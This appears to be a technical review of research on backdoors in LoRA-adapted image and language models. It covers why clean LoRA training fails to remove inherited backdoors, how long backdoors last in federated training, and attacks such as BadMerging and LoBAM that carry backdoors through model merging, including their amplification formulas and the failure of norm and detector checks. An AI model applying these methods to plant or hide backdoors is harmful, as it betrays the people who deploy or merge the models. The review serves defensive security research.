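Luong and Chen argue that LoRA fails to overwrite a backdoor mainly because its update is weak and points in unhelpful directions, whereas a common explanation is that a low-rank update is too simple. They analyse a linear classifier with weights W_pre + sΔW, where W_pre contains the backdoor, ΔW = BA is the update from clean training and s is its scaling factor.

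For a triggered input, W_pre pushes the prediction towards the attacker's target, and sΔW has to push it back to the correct class. The correct class wins whenever s is larger than

s* = (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) × (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of W_pre and ΔW, which measure how strongly each matrix can amplify an input. ρ_bd is the backdoor's push as a share of the maximum that W_pre allows. ρ_eff is the update's push towards the correct class on a clean input, minus the most the trigger can change that push, again as a share of the maximum.

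For example, suppose that ρ_bd is 0.5, ρ_eff is 0.25 and W_pre is 20 times as strong as ΔW. The threshold is then 2 × 20 = 40, whereas the usual scaling factor with α = 16 and r = 8 is only 2. (Luong and Chen define ρ_bd as the backdoor's minimum strength, but their proof uses it as a maximum. The formula holds if ρ_bd is the actual strength.)

Measurements on BERT and RoBERTa fit this account. In every layer, the largest singular value of the LoRA update was far below that of the pretrained weights. When the researchers increased s in a finished LoRA for LLaMA without further training, the ASR stayed near its maximum and then dropped sharply. A sufficiently strong low-rank update can therefore suppress a backdoor, although at s = 128 the model also became less accurate on clean text.

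Other kinds of LoRA provide further evidence that rank is not the only cause. On SST-2 with the rare-string trigger, BERT kept an ASR of 78% after full fine-tuning, but only 35 to 56% after fine-tuning with three LoRA variants, PiSSA, DoRA and OLoRA. These variants change LoRA's initialization or how it represents the update, but they still use low-rank matrices. Their advantage disappeared with the sentence trigger, where all three had an ASR of nearly 100%.

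Luong and Chen also suggest that the base model has often learned most of the user's task already, which leaves LoRA with little to learn. BERT with the rare-string backdoor, for instance, scored 86% on CR before any fine-tuning. This can't be the whole explanation, because LoRA raised the equivalent LLaMA model's accuracy on SST-2 from 51%, about the same as guessing, to 96%, and the ASR was still 100%.

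### A regularised LoRA

The proposed remedy, Regularized Low-Rank Adaptation (RoRA), changes LoRA in three ways.

- During training, it randomly drops 10% of the pretrained weights' contribution, so that the update has to learn more of the clean task itself.
- It penalises overlap between the update and the main directions of the pretrained weights, which may include those that respond to the trigger.
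- After training, it enlarges the update in the top three layers until its largest singular value matches that of the pretrained matrix.

The penalty is ‖UᵀB‖² + ‖AV‖², where U and V contain singular vectors of W_pre. It can have the intended effect only if U and V contain just the leading singular vectors. If they contain all of them, the penalty reduces to ‖B‖² + ‖A‖², which shrinks the update equally in every direction.

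RoRA reduced the average ASR to 9% on SST-2 and 5% on CR, and usually lost no more than about two points of clean accuracy. It made each training step at most 17% longer. It was much less effective against the sentence trigger on CoLA, where the ASR was still 60% for BERT and 75% for RoBERTa. The comparison also favours RoRA somewhat, because Luong and Chen report its best result from several runs and take the figures for ordinary LoRA and full fine-tuning from an earlier study.

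The random dropping seems to contribute most to lowering the ASR. On SST-2 with the sentence trigger, it reduced LLaMA's ASR from 100% to 13% without the other two changes, while the penalty alone left it at 98%. For RoBERTa, dropping alone left the ASR at 66%, and the complete method lowered it to 17%.

The dropping rate has to be chosen carefully. For LLaMA with the rare-string trigger, dropping 5% instead of 10% left the ASR at 54%, and dropping 30% worsened both the ASR and clean accuracy. Researchers can find the best rate because they know the trigger and can measure the ASR, but an ordinary user can't. RoRA has only been tested on language models.

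### Inherited backdoors in vision encoders

A search found only one study that fine-tuned a backdoored vision encoder with LoRA, and it does not closely match the language experiments.

Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, studied a learned backdoor that stays dormant until the victim fine-tunes the encoder on clean data. They tested LoRA once, on ResNet-18, a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and then adapted to classify the house-number digits in SVHN. LoRA trained 2.54% of the parameters, and the attack success rate (ASR) afterward was 55.0%. Full fine-tuning averaged 54.1% over five runs, so the comparison gave no sign that LoRA preserved the backdoor better.

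That ASR includes pictures that the model already assigned to the target class. In a similar experiment with full fine-tuning, the ASR was 54%, but the trigger changed the prediction to the target for 45% of pictures from other classes. The trigger may also account for part of the ASR without the backdoor. The attackers optimised it to fool ordinary fine-tuned models before they poisoned the encoder, and two older attacks reached almost the same ASR on SVHN, 52% and 54%. Testing the trigger on an unpoisoned fine-tuned encoder would show how much the backdoor contributes.

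Other experiments by Jin and colleagues show that full fine-tuning can remove a learned backdoor from a vision encoder. One older attack's ASR on CLIP fell from almost 100% to 2% after full fine-tuning on aerial photographs. The researchers also cite an older attack whose ASR drops from 99% to 0% when the user fine-tunes every layer instead of freezing some. They did not repeat these tests with LoRA, although doing so would be the closest match to Luong and Chen's work.

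Full fine-tuning does not always help in vision either. *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning* (2024) reports that fine-tuning all of a backdoored CLIP model on general captioned images gave poor protection, and attributes this to a mismatch between those images and the ones in the user's task.

An inherited backdoor can be outside the learned weights. In *Backdoor in Seconds*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2024) attacked a vision transformer without training it, by inserting a small lookup table after the layer that encodes the image patches. If the patch at a chosen position matches a stored trigger, the table replaces the representation of the whole image with that of an image from the target class. The attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 100%. LoRA usually leaves the patch encoder unchanged, so the trigger should still match the stored entry after LoRA fine-tuning.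 Full fine-tuning changes the encoder and might break the match. If so, the backdoor would survive LoRA because the encoder is frozen, rather than because of the weak updates that Luong and Chen describe. However, a user could notice that the model has an extra component.

### What the attacker controls

LoRA's resistance to planting and its failure at removal are compatible, because the attackers control different things.

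An attacker who supplies a few poisoned samples depends on the victim's training to turn them into a backdoor, so anything that makes the model learn rare examples more slowly helps the victim. Liang and colleagues tested this case.

The publisher of an adapter controls its training, so if the update is too weak, they can train for longer or increase the scaling factor. In the image benchmark of the previous section, a rank-8 LoRA reached an ASR of nearly 100%. Low rank therefore offers little protection to someone who downloads a finished adapter.

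When the attacker supplies the base model, the backdoor is already in the weights that LoRA freezes, so a small update helps the attacker because it is less likely to remove the backdoor. Raising the rank may not help, because in Luong and Chen's analysis the outcome depends on the update's strength and direction, and a higher rank doesn't guarantee that the update will be strong enough or in the right direction.

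Rank can also matter when other people keep changing the weights after the attack. In federated training, Vuillod and colleagues found that a well-planted backdoor lasted longer when the LoRA's rank was lower. In model merging, the people combining the models may scale down the attacker's update whatever its rank.

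## Backdoors in federated training with LoRA

In federated training, a backdoor has to survive averaging with honest updates and, once the attacker leaves, further training on clean data. Almost all the evidence on how LoRA affects backdoor survival in image models comes from the lifespan study by Vuillod and colleagues. They found that a low rank can shorten or lengthen a backdoor's lifespan, depending on how long the attacker has to plant it.

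### Averaging, clipping and forgetting

The usual way to combine the clients' updates is federated averaging. If n clients take part in a round and client k changes the model θ by Δ_k, the server computes

θ_new = θ + (λ/n) × (Δ₁ + … + Δ_n)

where λ is the server's learning rate. When λ is 1, the server simply adds the average change, so if one of ten clients is malicious, its change enters the model at a tenth of its size.

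The attacker could multiply the update by ten to make up for this. Norm clipping is the standard defence. The server measures the overall size of each update, ‖Δ‖, and shrinks any update that exceeds a limit τ:

Δ_clipped = Δ × min(1, τ/‖Δ‖)

Clipping is much less effective against an attacker who sends updates of ordinary size over many rounds than against one who sends enlarged updates in a single round. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested both cases in *BackFed*, a benchmark of federated attacks and defences, using CIFAR-10 and a small convolutional network without LoRA. Clipping reduced the ASR from 99.4% to 0% against the single-round attack, but only from 58.2% to 48.9% against a fixed patch that malicious clients trained into the model over 300 rounds.

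After the attacker leaves, the backdoor fades because honest clients' training keeps changing the weights it depends on. No client trains on pictures containing the trigger, so the data doesn't correct the backdoor directly. *Neurotoxin* (2022) identified this fading as a weakness of earlier attacks, since a federated system may train for a long time between the attack and deployment.

LoRA complicates the averaging, because each client returns changes to two matrices, and the product of two averages is not the average of the products. Suppose all clients start a round with the same A and B, and client k changes them by a_k and b_k. The weight update BA then changes by

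(B + b_k)(A + a_k) − BA = B a_k + b_k A + b_k a_k

Averaging the two matrices separately gives the correct average for the first two terms but not for the last, which is small if one round changes the matrices little. A malicious client's contribution therefore still shrinks to roughly a tenth. Dogani, İşler and Laoutaris (2026) nevertheless call this kind of averaging fragile in *IndexGuard*, a study of language models, because many different pairs of A and B give the same product and because it fails if clients use different ranks. According to *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (2026), federated LoRA systems for language models also typically process A and B separately and avoid checking their product, so clipping each matrix does not directly limit the change to the model.

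### The lifespan experiments

Vuillod and colleagues adapted a ViT-B/16 to EuroSAT, a set of 27,000 satellite images in ten land-use classes. They divided the training images unevenly among 100 clients and selected 10 at random in each of 1,500 rounds. Each selected client trained for two passes over its own images, and the server clipped every update at τ = 1. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on the query and value matrices at ranks 2, 8 and 32.

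Five of the clients were malicious and poisoned 25% of their images. They could take part only during an attack window, either the first 30 or the first 200 rounds of training, after which the researchers removed them. With random selection, one malicious client takes part every two rounds on average, so these windows allow about 15 and 100 malicious updates.

The study compared four attacks:

- The baseline adds a small red patch to one corner of each poisoned picture.
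- The distributed backdoor attack (DBA) splits that patch into four pieces. Each malicious client trains on one piece at a time, and the attacker later uses the whole patch as the trigger.
- Neurotoxin avoids the 5% of parameters that the latest global update changed most, so that honest training is less likely to overwrite the backdoor.
- A3FL keeps optimising the patch during training, partly against a copy of the model that has learned to resist it. It took more than 20 times as long to run as the others.

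The 60% lifespan is the last round at which the ASR is above 60%. The count starts at round 0 and includes the attack window, so a lifespan of 330 with a 200-round window means the backdoor lasted 130 rounds after the attackers left. Dao and colleagues count only the rounds after the attack and use a threshold of 50%, so the two studies' figures are not directly comparable.

### A short attack window

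With a 30-round window, a lower rank made the backdoor weaker. The baseline attack's final ASR was 83% at rank 2, 87% at rank 8 and 92% at rank 32, while clean accuracy was about 97% at all three ranks. Small differences in final ASR accompanied large differences in persistence. For example, A3FL's lifespan was 400 rounds at rank 32 but 90 at rank 8.

The model learns its ordinary task before it learns the backdoor. When the researchers let the attackers stay indefinitely, the attack success rate (ASR) did not start to rise until about round 15, although they sent poisoned updates from the start. At rank 32, clean accuracy reached 95% in round 6 and the ASR reached 95% in round 30. At rank 2, this took until rounds 12 and 53, so a 30-round attack window ended well before the model had fully learned the backdoor. Stopping training at round 12 would have produced an accurate model with almost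 no backdoor, but many federated systems keep training to adapt to new data.

Slower planting at low rank agrees with the kernel theory and text experiments in the previous section. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) also found that a backdoor was harder and slower to plant at rank 512 than at rank 1,024, when a malicious server attacked language models with about 8 billion parameters. However, low rank gave little protection against A3FL, which reached an ASR of 95% in 28 rounds at rank 2, compared with 26 under full fine-tuning. This is probably because A3FL optimises the trigger, which leaves less for the adapter to learn.

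Full fine-tuning did not fit the trend across ranks, and its lifespans varied widely between attacks. To find out why, Vuillod and colleagues repeated the baseline attack with full fine-tuning and attack windows of 40, 70 and 100 rounds. The final ASRs were 93.5%, 99.1% and 99.8%, yet the backdoor lasted more than three times as long with the 100-round window as with the 40-round one. Lifespans after a short attack therefore reflect how completely the attacker planted the backdoor more than how well the model retains it.

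### A long attack window

With a 200-round window, the backdoor instead lasted longer at lower ranks. The table below gives the 60% lifespan of the baseline attack, in rounds from the start of training. GTSRB is a dataset of traffic-sign images.

| Dataset and attackers | Full fine-tuning | Rank 32 | Rank 8 | Rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT, 5 attackers | 330 | 767 | 960 | over 1,500 |
| EuroSAT, 10 attackers | 363 | 812 | 982 | 1,254 |
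| EuroSAT, 2 attackers | 369 | 577 | 587 | 589 |
| GTSRB, 5 attackers | 365 | 699 | 887 | 986 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 attackers | 90 | 200 | 203 | 230 |

In the main experiment, full fine-tuning kept the backdoor working for 130 rounds after the attackers left, compared with 567 rounds for LoRA at rank 32 and 760 at rank 8. At rank 2, the backdoor still worked when training ended, 1,300 rounds after the attack.

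Vuillod and colleagues explain both results by the speed of learning. With a low rank, the model learns the backdoor more slowly, but the honest training that would overwrite it is also slower. If the attackers have time to finish planting the backdoor, the low rank then only slows its removal.

As evidence, the researchers measured how much the model's parameters drifted every 50 rounds. After round 500, the standard deviation of the changes was about 50 times smaller at rank 2 than under full fine-tuning, and about 10 times smaller at rank 32. Models that drifted more lost the backdoor sooner. The researchers also plotted the models' features for triggered pictures. At round 200, these pictures were mostly close to the target class under both full fine-tuning and rank-2 LoRA. By round 1,200, they had returned to their true classes under full fine-tuning but still formed a separate cluster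 at rank 2.

The drift measurements show only a correlation between drift and how long the backdoor lasts, and they are hard to compare across methods. LoRA's matrices A and B affect the model through their product, and if the calculation includes the frozen weights, LoRA's figure is automatically lower because those weights don't change. A stronger test would be to slow full fine-tuning until it drifted as little as LoRA, then check whether the backdoor lasted as long.

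Dao and colleagues did something close to this by varying the server's learning rate in training without LoRA. A fixed-patch backdoor was quicker to plant at a high rate than at a low one, but it also disappeared sooner. The same trade-off can arise without a limit on rank, which supports the explanation based on speed.

A later study by some of the same researchers also fits. *Model Poisoning Against Federated Model Adaptation with Chain of Bit-Flips* (Vuillod, Hector and colleagues, 2026) simulated hardware faults that changed a few parameters of one client's model. The resulting backdoor in a vision transformer persisted for at least 500 rounds on a set of pet photographs, where each client trained for 23 steps per round. On CIFAR-100, with 78 steps per round, it declined sharply after round 300. The attack did not use LoRA, and its trigger caused wrong answers in general rather than one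 chosen answer.

Clean LoRA training also failed to overwrite the inherited backdoors that Luong and Chen studied in language models, but those backdoors were in frozen weights. In federated training, the backdoor is in the LoRA matrices A and B, so honest clients can remove it if they change those matrices enough.

### How general the reversal is

LoRA outlasted full fine-tuning in every row of the table, but the differences between ranks are less consistent.

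On CIFAR-10 the order is the same, but lifespans range only from 90 to 230 rounds. Counted from round 0, these figures mean that the LoRA backdoors were gone within 30 rounds after the attackers left. The 90 rounds for full fine-tuning is odd because it falls inside the attack window, even though the ASR had reached 95% by round 30. CIFAR-10 has about twice as many training images as EuroSAT, so each round has about twice as many training steps and should overwrite a backdoor faster. That could halve a lifespan, but it can't explain a fall from over 1,300 post-attack rounds to 30 at rank 2.

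With two attackers, the backdoor's lifespan on EuroSAT barely differed between ranks 2, 8 and 32. The rank-2 model needed 186 rounds to reach an ASR of 95%, nearly the whole attack window, so the attackers probably had too little time to plant the backdoor thoroughly. The two effects of low rank may therefore have cancelled each other out. Whether an attack window counts as long thus depends on the number of malicious clients as well as the number of rounds.

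The rank-2 figures also vary without an obvious reason. When the five attackers poisoned 50% of their pictures instead of 25%, the backdoor's lifespan fell from over 1,500 rounds to 1,166, but at 100% it was over 1,500 again. The tables give single values with no measure of spread, so the exact gap between ranks 8 and 2 is uncertain.

Rank had the same effect on the Swin Transformer, which computes attention within small windows of the image. When LoRA was also added to the ViT's MLP layers, the backdoor's lifespan became shorter, less stable and closer to its lifespan under full fine-tuning, although the backdoor still lasted longer at lower ranks. The lifespans in the table may therefore be longer than those of a typical shared adapter, if image adapters resemble the language-model ones in Kliukovkin's census.

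The attackers' schedule may also affect how long a backdoor lasts. *STAIN-FL* (2026), which studied federated surveillance systems and does not mention LoRA, compared continuous poisoning with occasional poisoning. Continuous poisoning had a higher peak success rate, 77% against 57% on average. In one setting, however, its success rate settled below 25% within 53 rounds of the end of the attack, compared with 250 rounds for occasional poisoning. A high ASR at the end of an attack therefore does not always mean that the backdoor will last.

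### Which attack lasts longest

The ranking of the four attacks changed with the window and with LoRA. Under full fine-tuning, A3FL lasted longest with a 30-round window but not with a 200-round window. Vuillod and colleagues conclude that its earlier advantage came from fast planting. *SPA* (2025) had found that A3FL was the only older attack in its comparison that did not fade quickly after a 100-round window, and attributed this to A3FL's training method. That window may have been too short for the other attacks.

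Optimised triggers make lifespan harder to measure because they can work without a backdoor. Dao and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, such triggers could reach an attack success rate of up to 60%, the threshold for the 60% lifespan, before the attacker had poisoned the model. They also found an error in A3FL's published code that allowed triggered images to have impossible pixel values. The attack became much weaker when they corrected it.

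DBA's reputation comes from a comparison of four attackers, each with one piece of the trigger, against one attacker with the whole trigger. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, separated the effect of adding attackers from that of splitting the trigger in 875 training runs on image classifiers without LoRA. Adding attackers raised the ASR by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the setting. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the ASR by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions were tuned equally. On CIFAR-10, a trigger split in the original compact layout faded faster than the complete one. This is consistent with Vuillod and colleagues' finding that, with five malicious clients in every attack, DBA was less durable than the baseline at rank 2 with a 200-round window.

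Neurotoxin was also less durable than the baseline in that setting, although the original paper reported that it could double a backdoor's durability. Dao and colleagues found that Neurotoxin's advantage depends on whether the malicious clients share the same training data. If they don't, each client avoids different parameters, and their combined updates spread into parameters that honest clients change. LoRA may weaken the method further by leaving few parameters to choose from, but none of these experiments tests that directly.

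Many studies could not have revealed such differences. Of the 19 studies of coordinated federated attacks that Lian and colleagues reviewed, 12 reported no training after the attackers left.

### Resetting part of the adapter

LoRA slows both the planting and the forgetting of a backdoor, and Vuillod and colleagues wanted to keep only the first effect. They reset 1% of the parameters in A and B to their initial values every five rounds, choosing a different 1% each time, so every parameter is reset once in 500 rounds. The adapter starts without a backdoor, so each reset moves a small part of it back towards that state. Honest clients then retrain that part on the ordinary task.

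In the rank-2 experiment with a 200-round window, the backdoor disappeared within a few hundred rounds instead of surviving to the end of training. Clean accuracy differed by less than 0.5%, and the method had the same effect on the other three attacks. Unlike some methods for repairing a finished model, it doesn't require the server to have clean images or know the trigger.

Malicious clients that keep taking part after a reset can retrain the reset parameters to plant a backdoor, so the server still needs clipping or a way to exclude suspicious updates. Resetting would not help against a backdoor inherited from the base model, because it restores that model's behaviour. It is also weaker evidence for the overwriting explanation than it appears, because a reset directly erases part of the backdoor as well as forcing the model to relearn its task.

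### Follow-up studies

A search found no 2026 study that repeated the rank experiment on images or independently tested resetting. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) attacks federated vision transformers with LoRA, but the attack is meant to reconstruct clients' private pictures from their updates, not to plant a backdoor.

*ShadowFPT* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026), the closest image study of backdoors, uses prompts instead of LoRA. It attacked a version of CLIP that 20 clients trained together by updating only prompts, by default on the text side. With one malicious client, the ASR reached 90.4%. The attacker first optimised the trigger against the frozen image encoder, so its prompt update could stay close to those of honest clients. All clients took part in each of the 20 rounds, so this result measures how well the attack plants a backdoor but not how long the backdoor lasts after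 the attacker stops.

The main result for language models has the same limitation. Dogani and colleagues trained adapters with ten clients, two of which poisoned 5% of their data. The ASR approached 100% within 30 rounds, while clean accuracy remained stable. In a separate test with three attackers, the ASR was nearly 99% by round 9 when all three used the same trigger, but averaged only 33% by round 10 when each used a different one.

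## Backdoors that pass through model merging

An attacker who contributes a model to a merge has only one chance to insert a backdoor, whereas a malicious client in federated training can strengthen one over many rounds. The person merging also usually scales every contribution down. Backdoors in image classifiers can survive merging even when the attacker trains with LoRA, but the main LoRA attack may make the contribution conspicuously large.

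### How people merge models

Merging starts with several models that people have fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights, θ_pre. The task vector of model i is the change that fine-tuning made to those weights:

Δ_i = θ_i − θ_pre

For a LoRA, the task vector is BA in each adapted layer and zero elsewhere. The merged model is

θ_merged = θ_pre + λ₁Δ₁ + … + λ_nΔ_n

where the coefficient λ_i determines how much model i contributes. Four merging methods recur in the security studies:

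- Simple averaging gives each of the n models a coefficient of 1/n.
- Task arithmetic gives every model the same fixed coefficient, usually 0.3, however many models there are.
- TIES first reduces interference between the models. It sets the smallest changes in each task vector to zero, picks the dominant sign for each weight and drops the changes with the opposite sign. It then combines and scales the rest.
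- AdaMerging learns the coefficients, often a separate one for each layer of each model. It chooses those that make the merged model's predictions on unlabelled pictures as confident as possible.

Suppose three models change the same weight by +0.6, +0.2 and −0.3. Simple averaging adds 0.17 to the weight and task arithmetic adds 0.15. TIES drops the −0.3 and combines the two positive changes.

The studies below merge CLIP models. Contributors fine-tune the image encoder and leave the text encoder frozen, so the merged model can handle every contributor's task by comparing an image with the names of that task's classes.

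### Why merging weakens a backdoor

Merging shrinks a backdoor along with the rest of the attacker's update. In the earlier rank-one example, the trigger added 6 to the target class's score, enough to overcome the true class's lead of 4. With a merging coefficient of 0.3, the trigger adds 1.8, and in an average of six models it adds 1, so the prediction does not change.

*BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) found the same effect in fully fine-tuned CLIP models. BadNets, a standard attack with a fixed patch, had an ASR of 100% on CIFAR-100 before merging and 5% after task arithmetic with five clean models. As the researchers lowered the attacker's coefficient from 1 to 0, the features of triggered pictures moved gradually from a tight cluster in the target class to scattered positions that depended on what each picture showed.

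The attack in BadMerging, which has the same name as the paper, is designed to work with both small and large merging coefficients. The attacker first optimises a small patch that pushes the pre-trained model towards the target class, so that the patch has some effect even at a coefficient of 0. The attacker then fine-tunes the whole image encoder to respond to the patch. To imitate a merge with an unknown coefficient, the attacker mixes features from the pre-trained and backdoored encoders in random proportions during this training, and trains the encoder so that the mixtures are classified as the target class.

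With six models merged, BadMerging's on-task attack reached an ASR of 97 to 99% on CIFAR-100 under five merging methods. In an on-task attack, the trigger works on the attacker's own task. The merged model's average accuracy on clean pictures stayed within about 0.1 points of a clean merge's. An off-task attack targets a class from another contributor's task, and the attacker needs only the class name and a few pictures of it. With one car model as the target class, the off-task ASR was 89 to 96%.

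Some of this success comes from the patch itself. When the attacker contributed a clean CIFAR-100 model, the patch alone had an ASR of 18% under task arithmetic and 52% under TIES. In the off-task test, the patch alone reached 48% under task arithmetic, compared with 96% for the full attack.

### LoBAM: amplifying a LoRA backdoor

BadMerging requires full fine-tuning. In *LoBAM*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the attacker can use only LoRA. They used CLIP with the large ViT-L/14 image encoder and merged one malicious model with five benign ones, which other users had fully fine-tuned for different tasks. The table shows results for BadMerging under task arithmetic. Distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between the malicious model's weights and the pre-trained weights.

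| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, r = 4 | LoRA, r = 8 | LoRA, r = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-task ASR | 98.56% | 46.78% | 57.33% | 58.62% |
| Off-task ASR | 98.27% | 30.42% | 35.30% | 41.86% |
| On-task distance | 129.37 | 4.22 | 5.30 | 7.99 |
| Off-task distance | 171.72 | 3.68 | 6.50 | 9.15 |

Yin and colleagues suggest that LoRA's update is too small for the attack to work after merging. At rank 8, the update is 24 times smaller than the one from full fine-tuning. Size is probably not the only cause, because going from rank 8 to rank 16 made the on-task update 50% larger but raised the attack success rate (ASR) by only 1.3 points.

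LoBAM, their remedy, enlarges the part of the update that carries the backdoor. The attacker trains two LoRAs for the same task, one benign and one malicious, using BadMerging's training method for the second. The attacker then uploads

θ_upload = θ_benign + λ(θ_malicious − θ_benign)

Here λ is the attacker's amplification factor, not a merging coefficient. Let b be the benign model's task vector and d the difference between the malicious and benign models. The upload's task vector is b + λd. If λ = 6 and the person merging takes a simple average of six models, the attacker's contribution is

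(b + 6d) / 6 = b/6 + d

The malicious difference therefore enters the merged model at full strength, and the benign update at a sixth of its strength. Attackers in federated training enlarge their updates for the same reason, which norm clipping counters.

Under task arithmetic with a coefficient of 0.3, λ needs to be only about 3.3 to restore d to full strength. This fits the task-arithmetic experiments well, in which the attack success rate levelled off at about λ = 3.5 for on-task attacks and 4.5 for off-task attacks.

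The next table compares the two attacks when the attacker uses rank-8 LoRA. Each range covers three combinations of six datasets.

| Merging method | BadMerging, on-task ASR | LoBAM, on-task ASR | BadMerging, off-task ASR | LoBAM, off-task ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging | 52–58% | 96–99% | 35–47% | 96–100% |
| Task arithmetic | 40–57% | 99% | 32–50% | 97–100% |
| TIES | 40–66% | 98–100% | 45–56% | 95–100% |
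| AdaMerging | 10–36% | 74–86% | 16–36% | 71–90% |

AdaMerging was the only merging method that noticeably weakened LoBAM, but it did not do so reliably. LoBAM's attack success rate under AdaMerging was still at least 97% on the smaller ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, and at least 98% when the benign users also trained with LoRA. Where AdaMerging did weaken the attack, it may have given the malicious model smaller coefficients because the amplified update disturbed predictions on clean images, but Yin and colleagues do not report the coefficients.

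Rank made little difference once the attacker amplified the update. LoBAM's attack success rate was above 80% at ranks 2 and 4, and above 98% at rank 8. An attacker who controls the finished weights can therefore compensate for a small update by amplifying it, and so can the publisher of a single adapter.

### What the LoBAM experiments leave out

Yin and colleagues argue that simply scaling up the malicious model would not work, because this enlarges everything in it and not just the backdoor. When they tested uploading λθ_malicious, the attack success rate fell from 57% at λ = 1 to below 1% when λ was above 2. But this formula also multiplies the pre-trained weights, which would probably ruin any model. A fairer comparison would multiply only the malicious update, θ_malicious − θ_pre. Without that test, it is unclear whether the attacker needs the benign LoRA.

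The paper also gives no ASR for the trigger alone. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide something close to this control in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, a study of defences. They ran LoBAM on ViT-B/32 with rank 8 and λ = 4, using task arithmetic and three sets of six tasks. The off-task ASR was 86%, 93% and nearly 100%, which confirms that the attack works when another group runs it.

In the first two sets, the target was a class of car. The trigger already fooled a clean car classifier 54% of the time before any merging, so much of the 86% and 93% may not depend on a backdoor. In the third set, the target was a CIFAR-10 class, and the trigger's ASR on the clean classifier was 10%, about chance level, so the backdoor must account for nearly all of the attack's success.

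Yin and colleagues do not report accuracy on clean images for either the uploaded model or the merged one. Zhu and colleagues' merged model averaged 58% accuracy on the first set of tasks, compared with 81% for the separate models. They do not give the accuracy of a merge of clean LoRAs, so the drop may come from merging itself.

### The search for λ always gives the same answer

Yin and colleagues describe an automatic search that adjusts λ to keep the norm (overall size) of the uploaded weights within a certain range. In the algorithm as printed, λ starts at 7, halfway between limits of 4 and 10. At each step, if the new norm is larger than the previous one, the current λ becomes the upper limit. Otherwise, it becomes the lower limit. The next λ is halfway between the updated limits.

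The "previous norm" starts at −1, so the first comparison always lowers the upper limit. If the norm grows with λ, the search continues as follows.

| λ tried | Norm compared with the previous one | New limits |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Larger | 4 and 7 |
| 5.5 | Smaller | 5.5 and 7 |
| 6.25 | Larger | 5.5 and 6.25 |
| 5.875 | Smaller | 5.875 and 6.25 |
| 6.0625 | Larger | 5.875 and 6.0625 |

The gap between λ and 6 halves at every step, so the search converges to 6 for any model whose norm grows with λ. If the norm shrank as λ grew, every comparison would lower the upper limit and the search would converge to 4.

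The printed algorithm measures the norm of all the uploaded weights, including the pre-trained ones. Measuring the distance from the pre-trained weights would make more sense, but it would not change the answer, because that distance grows steadily with λ in the paper's figures, from 34.59 at λ = 4 to 102.08 at λ = 10.

The search therefore just picks a constant that depends only on the starting limits. It never compares the upload with a benign model, so it does nothing to make the two similar in size. The actual code may differ from the printed version.

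### Whether a size check would expose the attack

Yin and colleagues accept that a user could reject a model that is unusually far from the pre-trained weights. They argue that LoBAM avoids this, because its distance at λ = 6 is 57.03 and that of the benign models is 61.82. (The fully fine-tuned BadMerging model in their earlier comparison, at 129.37, would stand out more.)

The benign models in this comparison are fully fine-tuned, but on a site for sharing adapters, the other contributors would use LoRA too. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026), for example, merges eight rank-16 LoRAs for image classification as a realistic case.

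LoBAM's published distances can be used to estimate the size of a benign LoRA update. At high values of λ, the upload's distance from the pre-trained weights grows by about 11.3 for each unit of λ, so the attacker's malicious and benign models must be about 11.3 apart. The malicious model is about 5.3 from the pre-trained weights, so the benign model must be between about 6 and 17 from them. Fitting the length of b + λd to all five reported distances, where b is the benign update and d is the difference between the malicious and benign models, gives a distance of about 12 for the benign model.

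At λ = 6, the upload would then be nearly five times as far from the pre-trained weights as the attacker's own benign LoRA. Comparing norms might expose the attack if other contributors' LoRAs are similar in size, but LoRAs for different tasks may vary widely. The attacker could also choose a smaller λ. By the same estimate, the upload would match the benign LoRA in size at a λ of about 1.9, but that is well below the 3.5 at which the on-task ASR levelled off.

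The attack may be both more effective and easier to notice when benign users train with LoRA. When every benign user did so, Yin and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 98 to 100%. They did not test whether the attack is easier to notice. They report no distances for those models and do not apply a norm check in any experiment.

The upload might also be poor at its advertised task, and a user could discover this with a few clean test pictures. With λ = 6, its task vector is six times the malicious update minus five times the benign one. The estimated benign update is more than twice as long as the malicious one, so the subtraction dominates, and the upload moves strongly in the opposite direction from ordinary training on the task. Figures from Zhu and colleagues give some reason to doubt that it would perform poorly. The attacker's model for reading house numbers scored 92.4% on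 its own, close to the 93.3% of a clean LoRA, although it is unclear whether the first figure is for the amplified model.

A rank check would be less useful because the sum of two rank-8 updates has a rank of at most 16, so an attacker could publish it as an ordinary rank-16 LoRA.

### The detection tests

Yin and colleagues used three other tests to argue that LoBAM is hard to detect. The first compared the weights of 60 benign and 20 malicious models with t-SNE, a method for plotting complex data in a few dimensions. The two groups looked mixed together in every layer, but t-SNE mainly preserves which points are close neighbours and can distort larger distances, so it can't replace measuring the norms.

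The other two tests examined the merged model. Neural Cleanse looks for a class that the model can be made to predict with an unusually small trigger, and it flags models that score above 2. The LoBAM merges scored between 0.83 and 1.57. Scale-up checks whether predictions stay the same when pixel values are multiplied. Its threshold is 0.9, and the merges scored between 0.32 and 0.64.

The two defences failed to detect the attack, but these results don't show that LoRA or amplification made it harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues had already found that fully fine-tuned BadMerging models averaged about 1.2 on Neural Cleanse, and the LoBAM paper gives no scores for clean merges.

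Testing each contribution separately cannot catch every attack either. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier attack, MergeBackdoor, in which several models behave harmlessly alone but form a backdoored model when merged. The attacker has to control all the specialised models in the merge, which is much harder than contributing one.

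### Backdoors as task vectors

In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) treat a backdoor as a separate task vector, which they calculate by subtracting the weights of a clean model from those of a backdoored model fine-tuned for the same task. LoBAM amplifies this same difference. When they added increasing amounts of this backdoor vector to a clean model, the attack success rate rose sharply and accuracy on clean images remained stable.

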